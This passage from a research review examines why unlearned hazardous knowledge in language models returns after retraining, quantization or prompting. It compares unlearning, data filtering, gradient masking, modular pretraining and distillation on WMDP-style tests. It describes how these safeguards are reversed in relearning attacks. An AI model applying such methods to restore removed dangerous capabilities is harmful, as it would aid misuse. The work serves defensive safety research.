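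An unlearned model may predict text very badly and still pick many of the right answers, as OLMo-7B does without its super weights. DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on hazardous text by a factor of about 10³¹, but its biology score fell only from 69.8% to 64.1%. In Qwen3-32B, NPO raised this perplexity by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, while the biology score rose slightly, from 81.5% to 83.0%. Ataee and Triantafillou say they can't tell from their data whether the questions miss a real effect of unlearning in such cases. Nine other methods left Qwen3-32B with biology scores between 82.8% and 83.1%. Scores this uniform could also come from an error in loading the altered models for the test, so the Qwen results need checking before anyone treats them as evidence about larger models.

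Recovery on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a model could again help someone cause harm. The model only has to recognize the right answer among those listed. To give useful help, it would have to produce correct information without options, and often combine many steps. A retrained model might regain its WMDP score but still be unable to write a long, accurate answer, much as DeepSeek-R1 without its super experts could still predict text but not solve long maths problems.

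Deeb and Roger's method is hard to extend to skills such as programming, which don't divide into the independent facts it requires. Evaluators could instead have experts grade written answers from the original, unlearned and retrained models, and compare those answers with ones from a model that never learned the subject.

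## What carries the recovered knowledge

An unlearned ability can return for at least four possible reasons, so its return doesn't show that the network had a backup for it. Unlearning may have left the original store of knowledge intact and only blocked its expression (suppression). It may have destroyed that store but left a second store, or a second route to the same answer. It may have removed the facts but left enough related knowledge for the model to relearn them quickly. Or it may have damaged the whole model so badly that it couldn't use the knowledge it still had until retraining repaired the damage.

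Only a second store or route would resemble the parallel pathways behind synthetic lethality. The four explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Suppression of one store | Removing the block restores the facts without retraining, through the same components as before |
| Second store or route | The facts return through other components, and removing those as well prevents the return |
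| Fast relearning | A model that never knew the facts learns them just as quickly |
| Repair of general damage | General accuracy returns at the same time, and text on any subject helps |

More than one can be true of the same model.

### Repair and fast relearning

Repairing general damage accounts for little of the recovery after the more careful unlearning methods. RMU, for example, barely lowered Llama-3.1-8B's general accuracy, so there was little damage to repair.

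Fast relearning is harder to rule out, because the test requires a model that never had the knowledge. Training one from scratch is expensive for language models but not for small image classifiers. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and used nine existing methods to make them unlearn one class. The unlearned models then recognized less than 5% of that class's pictures. But with several of the methods, those pictures still formed their own cluster in the network's internal features, so the network could still distinguish them from the other classes and had mainly lost the label.

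To measure how much remained, Ha and colleagues averaged the features of five pictures from the forgotten class and used that average to recognize the rest. They repeated the test on CIFAR-100, where the models had unlearned ten of 100 classes. The table gives the share of forgotten pictures that each model then recognized:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with Boundary Expand | 99.98% | 100% |
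| Unlearned with DELETE | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| Unlearned with UNSC | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Never trained on the forgotten classes | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| Unlearned with Spotter | 0.2% | 3.0% |

The model that had never seen the CIFAR-10 class recognized 58.7% of the class's pictures, because the features it had learned for other classes also separate this one. UNSC's 71.1% is only about 12 points higher, so most of it could come from related knowledge rather than surviving knowledge of the class. The excess for Boundary Expand is 41 points, which is much better evidence that the class's own features survived. Part of the excess may be memory of particular pictures, since the original model had trained on the same ones.

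Spotter, Ha and colleagues' method, trains the network to scatter the forgotten pictures instead of leaving them in a cluster. Its scores are far below those of the model that never saw the classes, so it does more than undo the training on them. A test based on averages can't recover a scattered class, but another test might. Earlier methods that retrained the classifier on a few pictures had mostly failed to recover the class even when the cluster was intact, so one failed recovery test is weak evidence of removal.

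Related knowledge helps less with arbitrary facts, as Deeb and Roger showed with a control that used invented birth years. Doshi and Stickland's models recovered after training on unrelated data, which fast relearning also can't explain. Much of the knowledge must still have been in these language models' weights.

### Evidence that unlearning blocks facts

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) compares how strongly individual neurons support or oppose a fact before and after unlearning. Erasing the fact should weaken the support from neurons that encouraged it, while hiding it should leave that support intact and cause other neurons to oppose the fact. The paper calls these opposing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons" and finds that unlearning methods tend to produce them rather than erase the fact.

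Like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in ordinary models, these neurons push against the right answer, but unlearning creates them. They are direct evidence of suppression. The method measures the influence of individual neurons, though, so it could miss a second, dormant store of the knowledge.

Knowledge can return quickly even if the model has only one store of it, provided that unlearning suppressed that store and did not erase it. This was the case in Deeb and Roger's model, which held the facts in its first half while unlearning changed only the second half.

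A model's output can get stronger without the knowledge having returned. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) takes a small model that reports which attributes an input has and trains it to stop reporting one of them. The paper counts that attribute as recovered only if the model can again distinguish inputs that have it from inputs that don't. Similarly, a language model that begins to write confidently about a forgotten subject has recovered the knowledge only if its answers are right.

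### Why retraining undoes some changes first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. An MLP's output for one token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Over many tokens, these points spread widely along a few directions and very little along most others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Xiao and colleagues call the high-variance directions dominant components and the rest minor components.

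They tracked the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B through unlearning and retraining. For each direction $v_k$, they calculated the share of the change that retraining reversed:

$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

where $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the outputs in the original, unlearned and retrained models, and the angle brackets pick out the part of a change that lies along $v_k$. A value of 1 means complete reversal and 0 means none. Unlearning had mostly moved the outputs along dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along minor components.

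Their two theorems derive this pattern. According to the first, the average squared change that unlearning makes along a direction is proportional to that direction's variance $\sigma_k^2$, apart from a small noise term. According to the second, the share reversed after T steps of retraining is

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where c is a positive constant. In the derivation, each training step moves the outputs in proportion to the gradient for the current example, and these gradients vary most along the same directions as the outputs themselves. Both unlearning and retraining therefore act most strongly along the dominant components.

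Suppose one direction has a variance of 100, another has a variance of 1, and c is 0.001. By the first theorem, unlearning makes a change ten times as large along the high-variance direction, say 10 units compared with 1. After 30 steps, retraining has reversed 95% of the larger change and 3% of the smaller one, leaving 0.50 and 0.97 units. Most of the original change is gone, and what remains is mainly along the low-variance direction, where reversing 95% would take 3,000 steps.

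The derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear for small changes in its weights and that the retraining text varies along the same directions as the unlearned text. It describes MLP outputs, which may not change with the accuracy of the model's answers.

Under the formula, even minor components eventually recover. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that minor components may not recover, because they carry details specific to each example and the effects of different training examples therefore cancel out. Dominant components carry what passages on the same topic have in common.

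This account fits suppression well. If unlearning mainly disturbs what the passages share, the details of individual facts stay in place, and retraining on a few facts can restore access to the others. But the theorems don't show how many components hold a fact, so unlearning could have blocked two stores in the same way.

### A method that targets the minor components

Xiao and colleagues used this result to design a training method called minor component unlearning (MCU). MCU subtracts the parts of the model's outputs along the mean and the highest-variance directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so training has to act on the remaining parts.

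They used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining each model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the rest. They applied MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the MLPs to give outputs for unwanted text at right angles to the original ones. They also combined it with CIR, which filters shared directions out of the weight updates, and compared it with SAM, which seeks weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, where guessing scores about 25%:

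| Method | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

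Without CIR, MCU made little difference, except when combined with RMU on the dates. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy after retraining by a further 3 to 9 points, nearly to chance on the biology questions. General accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the original. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and SAM did better than MCU on the cyber questions.

They tested whether the dominant directions matter in particular by subtracting the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead. On the cyber questions, accuracy after retraining was 31.6% with the dominant directions removed, 36.9% with middle-ranked ones and 37.6% with random ones. The biology scores were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. The order agrees with the theory, but the biology set has only 144 questions, so about 29 were held out, and a three-point difference there is about one question.

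Leaving out the special treatment of the mean raised biology accuracy after retraining to 35.4%, which is worse than CIR without MCU. In the other two models tested, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions after retraining by 5 to 9 points.

These results show that unlearning can withstand a fixed amount of retraining without ruining the model. The facts may still be there, though, since the same theory predicts that a change along a minor component can be slow to reverse without being permanent.

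### Facts that return through indirect questions

If a model can't answer a direct question but can answer an indirect one, it may have a second route to the fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can't name Tom Cruise's nationality but can name the continent of his country. Researchers call these indirect questions multi-hop because they join several facts. *Breaking Chains* (2024) uses the question "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" to illustrate the problem. A model that has lost either the CEO's name or his birthplace should no longer be able to answer by reasoning.

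Qian and colleagues wrote questions with six logical structures about general facts and the Harry Potter books, and used them to test six unlearning methods on three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the methods, NPO, removed 71.9% of the model's original accuracy on direct questions, but only 31.4% on questions that require eliminating alternatives and 26.8% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false conclusion.

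Other methods had the opposite effect. RMU removed 22.0% of the same model's accuracy on direct questions and 81.3% on elimination questions. Across all methods and models, models kept more of their original accuracy on indirect questions than on direct ones in 62 of the 108 comparisons, a modest tendency.

The difference was clearer when Qian and colleagues tried to recover the missing answers without retraining. They sampled several answers to the same question, emphasized its key words, or stored the model's weights at lower precision. In 40 of 54 comparisons, they recovered a larger share of the answers to indirect questions than to direct ones. For example, in the Llama model unlearned by gradient ascent, sampling recovered 42.4% of the answers to direct questions and 56.3% of the answers to indirect ones.

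None of these methods supplies the missing facts, so relearning can't explain the results. Lower precision alone recovered 85.7% of the gradient-ascent model's direct answers. If unlearning changes a weight by less than the rounding step, rounding can cancel the change. The recovery therefore shows that the weights still held the information needed to produce the facts, but not whether unlearning had blocked access to a store of those facts or slightly altered the store.

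Correct answers to indirect questions don't prove that there is a second store either. One store may serve both direct and indirect questions, and unlearning may block only the direct ones. Some indirect questions are also easier. A model that retains only partial information about a person's nationality may still pick the right continent, and an elimination question narrows the choice. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly suppresses direct retrieval and leaves the underlying relations between facts intact. They measured only the answers, so testing that conclusion would require removing the components that produce the direct and indirect answers.

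### Where networks store facts

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) attributed each fact to about four neurons on average. Suppressing those neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%. The drop was only partial, perhaps because other components also held the fact or because later ones compensated for the loss.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for facts stored in more than one place in two multilingual models. For each fact, they located the relevant neurons and kept those whose suppression barely lowered the probability of the right answer. They then suppressed these neurons in pairs. They called two neurons degenerate knowledge neurons if suppressing both lowered the probability substantially, which is synthetic lethality for a single fact. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends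 the idea to larger groups of neurons, each able to express the same fact.

Such a pair may not be two separate stores, though, because probability, like loss and perplexity, can exaggerate interactions. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a logit margin of 4 for the right one, and each suppression lowers that margin by 2. The probability of the right answer falls from 98% to 88% after one suppression and to 50% after both. Chen and colleagues also chose their candidates by scores from the intact model, and such scores can miss a dormant backup entirely.

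They point out that a degenerate neuron may also store other facts. Removing every store of one fact could therefore damage unrelated knowledge.

Knowing where a model stores a fact may not help much in deciding what to change. Peter Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), tested causal tracing, which locates a fact by restoring activations in a corrupted run, and found that the locations gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit. Deeb and Roger's two-part model shows that training can change an answer through layers that don't store it.

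Phillip Guo and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), distinguished the components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. They found that edits to the lookup components resisted relearning better than edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. The suppression explanation predicts this, because blocking the output leaves the stored fact available for retraining.

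More recent papers disagree about how useful location is for unlearning. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the success of unlearning does not depend causally on targeting the parameters that location methods select. But those methods may select the wrong parameters, and checking one method against another assumes that the other is right. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by choosing which weights will store a fact before training the model on it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) uses location as one piece of evidence in choosing which weights to update, and considers whether that choice should change during unlearning.

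How much the target knowledge overlaps with other knowledge may matter as much as where it is located. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, models that represented different knowledge more separately achieved a better balance between forgetting the target and keeping the rest.

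### Concepts that reappear in other neurons

Even if researchers destroy the part of a network that stores some knowledge, retraining can store it again elsewhere. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used small models trained to label names in text. They ranked each model's neurons by the strength of their response to place names, then set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a compact language model, the labelling score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915.

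The concept returned in earlier layers than before, often in neurons that had originally responded to similar words. Lo and colleagues suggest that these neurons were already suited to relearning it. They were not a ready backup, which would have kept the model working without retraining.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about deleted knowledge. The retraining used labelled examples of the same task, so it could have taught the concept again, and there was no control model that had never learned it. The pruning was also far from specific, lowering the score for place names by 95% and the score for all names by 96%, so much of the recovery may be repair of general damage.

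### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test directly for a second store by training two models on the same data, except that only one sees a set of harmless facts. They would make that model unlearn the facts, find and remove any backups, and retrain both models on some of the facts. How quickly the facts left out of retraining returned would show whether the model that originally saw them still had an advantage.

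The backups are hard to find because the unlearned model no longer gives the answers researchers want to trace. Researchers could instead remove the main store from the original model and search for backups there, much as Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads after removing the name movers. They could also retrain the unlearned model briefly and see which components produce the answers, though those components might have learned the facts only during retraining.

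If a second store carries the recovery, removing it should slow relearning to the rate of a model that never knew the facts, while removing the same number of comparable components should not. If the original store is only blocked, relearning should stay fast until researchers remove that store. If related knowledge is responsible, the model that never knew the facts should learn them just as quickly from the start.

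The comparison also needs a check for general damage, because a model that has lost many components may learn everything more slowly. Researchers could measure how quickly each model learns a subject that neither has seen. They might also have to repeat the search, since a backup can have its own backups.

None of the studies discussed here combines all these steps. Chen and colleagues removed pairs of neurons that may store the same fact, Deeb and Roger measured relearning on held-out facts, and Ha and colleagues included a model that had never seen the forgotten class. Adapting LACUNA's method of choosing where a model stores a fact, so that it plants the same fact in two places, could be a good first test because researchers would know in advance which backup the search should find.

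## Training methods meant to leave nothing to recover

Finding every place where a finished model stores a fact is hard, so some researchers try to control how knowledge enters the model or where it ends up. They keep hazardous text out of the training data, confine what the model learns from that text to parts they can delete, or copy the model's harmless behaviour into new weights. If such a method works, retraining the model on the hazardous subject should take about as long as training a model that has never been trained on it.

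### Filtering the training data

The simplest approach is to remove hazardous text before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. Their strong filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. Their weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage a small classifier readmitted flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

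O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on filtered data, and then retrained them on papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted the longest attack, which lasted 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' hazardous scores either. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

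A model trained on filtered text never had the knowledge, apart from whatever the filter missed, so it sets the standard for the other methods. But these models were weak. Even the unfiltered one scored only a little over 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and a stronger model might learn the subject from less text. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 305 million tokens is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power; making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

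They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above chance. They therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In other studies that use the full set, some of what looks like surviving knowledge may be this kind of guesswork.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. They hid only the medical words and phrases in each document, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Dropping whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with a 30th of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better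 in larger models.

Filtering had a smaller advantage over unlearning when they retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text. The model trained with medical words hidden took 13 times as many tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss as the model unlearned with RMU. The model trained with medical documents dropped took only 1.5 times as many. One possible reason is that the document filter left medical passages in documents about other subjects.

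Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the released models resemble the experimental ones.

### How filtered knowledge can get back in

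A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it when the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood retraining together with an abstract in the prompt.

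The questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. The test therefore shows that filtered models can understand hazardous text, but it doesn't show that they would be much help to someone who already has the text. The danger would be greater if a model could search for many such texts and combine them.

Filters can also miss hazardous material inside harmless documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

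Even text with no correct hazardous facts can raise a filtered model's test scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on false statements about hazardous biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn, but the models' scores often rose. They suspect the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test questions. Related knowledge similarly helped Ha and colleagues' image classifier recognize a class it had never seen. Neither experiment tests whether a language model could work out a hazardous fact by combining harmless ones, which would be a more serious failure of filtering.

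Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can behave harmfully without such knowledge.

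### Confining knowledge to parts that researchers can delete

In ordinary training, any passage of text can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these changes so that chosen text updates only chosen weights, which researchers can delete after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for that subject. Training followed three rules:

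- On articles labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved parts learn from it.
- On a sample of articles about other subjects, the reserved parts are set to zero, so the rest of the network has to manage without them.
- On all remaining articles, the whole network makes the prediction and learns from it.

After training, they set the reserved parts to zero. The first rule stops labelled text from creating a second store of biology knowledge elsewhere, and the second makes the reserved parts dispensable for everything else. The rest of the network can learn biology only from unlabelled text.

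They then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. The table shows how much biology text this took:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

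Masking therefore worked about as well as filtering, though some of its resistance to recovery may come from the model being slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues also compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability. The later part of the masked model's recovery then matched that of the model filtered only for biology. They estimate that masking lowered general ability about as much as training with 5% or 6% less computing power would.

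Masking has a clearer advantage when some hazardous text has no label. Once the reserved parts begin to specialize, unlabelled text on the same subject also updates mainly those parts. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model with 64 million parameters that learned English and Spanish. Spanish was the knowledge to remove, and they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but all these models are tiny by current standards.

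Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each layer has a main MLP that is always active and a small extra MLP for each restricted subject. If $m_i$ is 1 when module $E_i$ is on and 0 when it is off, these MLPs together add

$$\sum_i m_i\,E_i(x)$$

to the residual stream. A developer can switch the modules on or off for different users instead of training a separate filtered model for each. For the five combinations of subjects in their main test, this took a fifth of the training that filtering did.

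The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every model size, switching modules off gave nearly the same result as filtering. When half the training text had no label, the modular model predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model matched an ordinary one at 85%. Much of a model's success on such text can come from general knowledge of language, which may explain why even the lower figure is 60%.

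The modular models also resisted retraining about as well as filtered ones, but this test used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Moving knowledge within a finished model

Both of these methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate hazardous knowledge in three already trained mixture-of-experts models, including ones with 26 billion and 35 billion parameters.

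In each layer, they found the eight experts that the router favoured most on hazardous text compared with ordinary text. They copied these experts and weakened the originals. In further training, hazardous text updated only the copies, while ordinary text updated only the original experts and couldn't be routed to the copies. They also trained the router to send hazardous text to the copies. Finally, they deleted the copies and applied a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

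They then compared this method, called REX, with RMU alone. The table shows scores on WMDP's biology questions before and after training on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with life-science material removed:

| Model | Original | RMU, before and after | REX, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1%, 78.3% | 32.4%, 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4%, 82.0% | 29.6%, 55.0% |
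| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2%, 60.8% | 33.6%, 41.3% |

These results show that a developer can continue training the full model and still produce a safer public version, but they don't show that REX resists an attacker. Jin and colleagues reattached the copied experts before the extra training and deleted them again afterwards, so the copies could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. Someone who downloads the released model wouldn't have the copies, and retraining would change the weights that remain. The experiment also didn't include a model that never had the knowledge for comparison.

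The results for Intern-S2 also show how removing two parts together can do more than removing each separately. Deleting the copies is one removal and the RMU cleanup is the other:

| Intern-S2 after relocation | WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Copies kept, no cleanup | 79.4% |
| Copies deleted, no cleanup | 64.3% |
| Copies kept, after cleanup | 61.9% |
| Copies deleted, after cleanup | 29.6% |

Deleting the copies lowers the score by 15.1 points and the cleanup lowers it by 17.5, but the two together lower it by 49.8, an interaction of +17.2 points. We would expect this if the copies and the rest of the model could each supply some of the same answers, but there are other possible explanations. The cleanup was trained with the copies absent, so it may work less well when they are present. Measuring the score as accuracy can also make two additive reductions in the margin look super-additive.

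Either way, deleting the copies left nearly three-quarters of the model's score above chance. Most of the drop to 29.6% came with the cleanup, and RMU on its own is easy to reverse. An attack on the released Intern-S2 model might therefore recover much more than the reported scores suggest.

### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to test whether a model's behaviour shows which abilities it still has. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs.

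When retrained on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Because the outputs were nearly the same, the difference must come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept. This is strong evidence that unlearning can leave an ability in the network even when the outputs show no trace of it.

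Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers. Students that started from random weights relearned the removed material much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it. The result depended on the teacher. In an arithmetic test, the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU produced a poor teacher, with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

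Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the unlearned model to replace. When α is 0, the student is identical to the unlearned model. When α and β are both 1, it starts from random weights. Higher values of α made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the student matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing power. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

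The method was less convincing on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, than on much smaller models. It slowed the return of WMDP knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### Training a model to resist tampering

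Developers can also train a model so that later changes to its weights restore less of the hazardous ability. According to *TamperBench* (2026), evaluators often test only the unaltered model, although even harmless retraining can weaken its safeguards.

Lee and colleagues tested two such methods. One was SAM, which Xiao and colleagues had compared with their own method. The other, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's internal representation of unwanted material. Both lost much of their resistance as Lee and colleagues extended retraining from 40 steps to 500. A third method, TAR, simulates retraining attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their tests because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate. They cite earlier work in which it resisted retraining poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

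*DETER* (2026) instead starts during pretraining, combining filtering with extra training steps that push the model away from predicting medical text. With filtering alone, the largest model, which has about 1 billion parameters, needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to recover, meaning that its loss matched that of a model trained without filtering. With the extra steps, recovery took 2.09 million tokens, 21 times as many but still only 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining.

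These figures are hard to reconcile with the 85 million tokens that Shilov and colleagues needed to retrain a smaller filtered model, or the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. The studies removed different subjects and used different tests. A fall in loss on medical papers may also partly come from the model learning how such papers are written, which wouldn't help it answer questions. Token counts for filtering differ much more between studies than they do between filtering and most other methods within one study, so a count is hard to interpret without a filtered model tested in the same way.

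### What else the model loses

Removing every route to a hazardous ability may also remove parts that harmless abilities need. The Qwen3.5 results fit this concern. RMU left the model's MMLU score at 82.4%, but the hazardous knowledge came back. REX removed more of that knowledge and kept more of it out, but lowered MMLU to 77.2%. Across the three models Jin and colleagues tested, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the MMLU loss, although they contain only 15% of the questions. Scores on the remaining subjects fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

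Removing cybersecurity knowledge did less damage to general performance. In Intern-S2, REX lowered the score on hazardous cyber questions from 58.9% to 26.3%, while MMLU fell only from 85.0% to 84.1%. But multiple-choice tests can miss wider damage. The same treatment lowered Gemma 4's score on school maths problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, though general instruction training restored it to 69.9%. Gradient difference did more harm, reducing Qwen3.5's maths score from 85.8% to zero while MMLU fell by less than four points.

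*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) attributes the collapse of models under gradient ascent to this kind of sharing, since weights involved in the unwanted knowledge also support unrelated abilities. Filtering avoids that problem because it deletes nothing from the network, and the model can develop whatever shared mechanisms it needs from the remaining text. Roland and colleagues found that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering reduced their ability on the removed subjects by increasing amounts, but reduced their ability on other subjects only a little.

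Filtering can still weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects by removing useful text. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little knowledge of biology along with medicine, but nothing measurable in other fields. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out biology articles, the model became worse at predicting text on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Some of this loss comes from imprecise filters. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. At least part of the damage is avoidable, because Rathi and Radford preserved more biology by hiding individual words than by dropping whole documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

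Dropping 8% of documents may matter more for larger models than it did for O'Brien and colleagues' models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models do best with no filtering at all when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful, though that study concerns quality filters, not hazard filters.

Keeping neighbouring knowledge could also make the hazardous subject easier to relearn. Shilov and colleagues' two filters give a rough measure of this effect in a small model. Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well as biology, rather than biology alone, raised the amount of text needed for relearning by only about 8%, from 85 to 92 million tokens.
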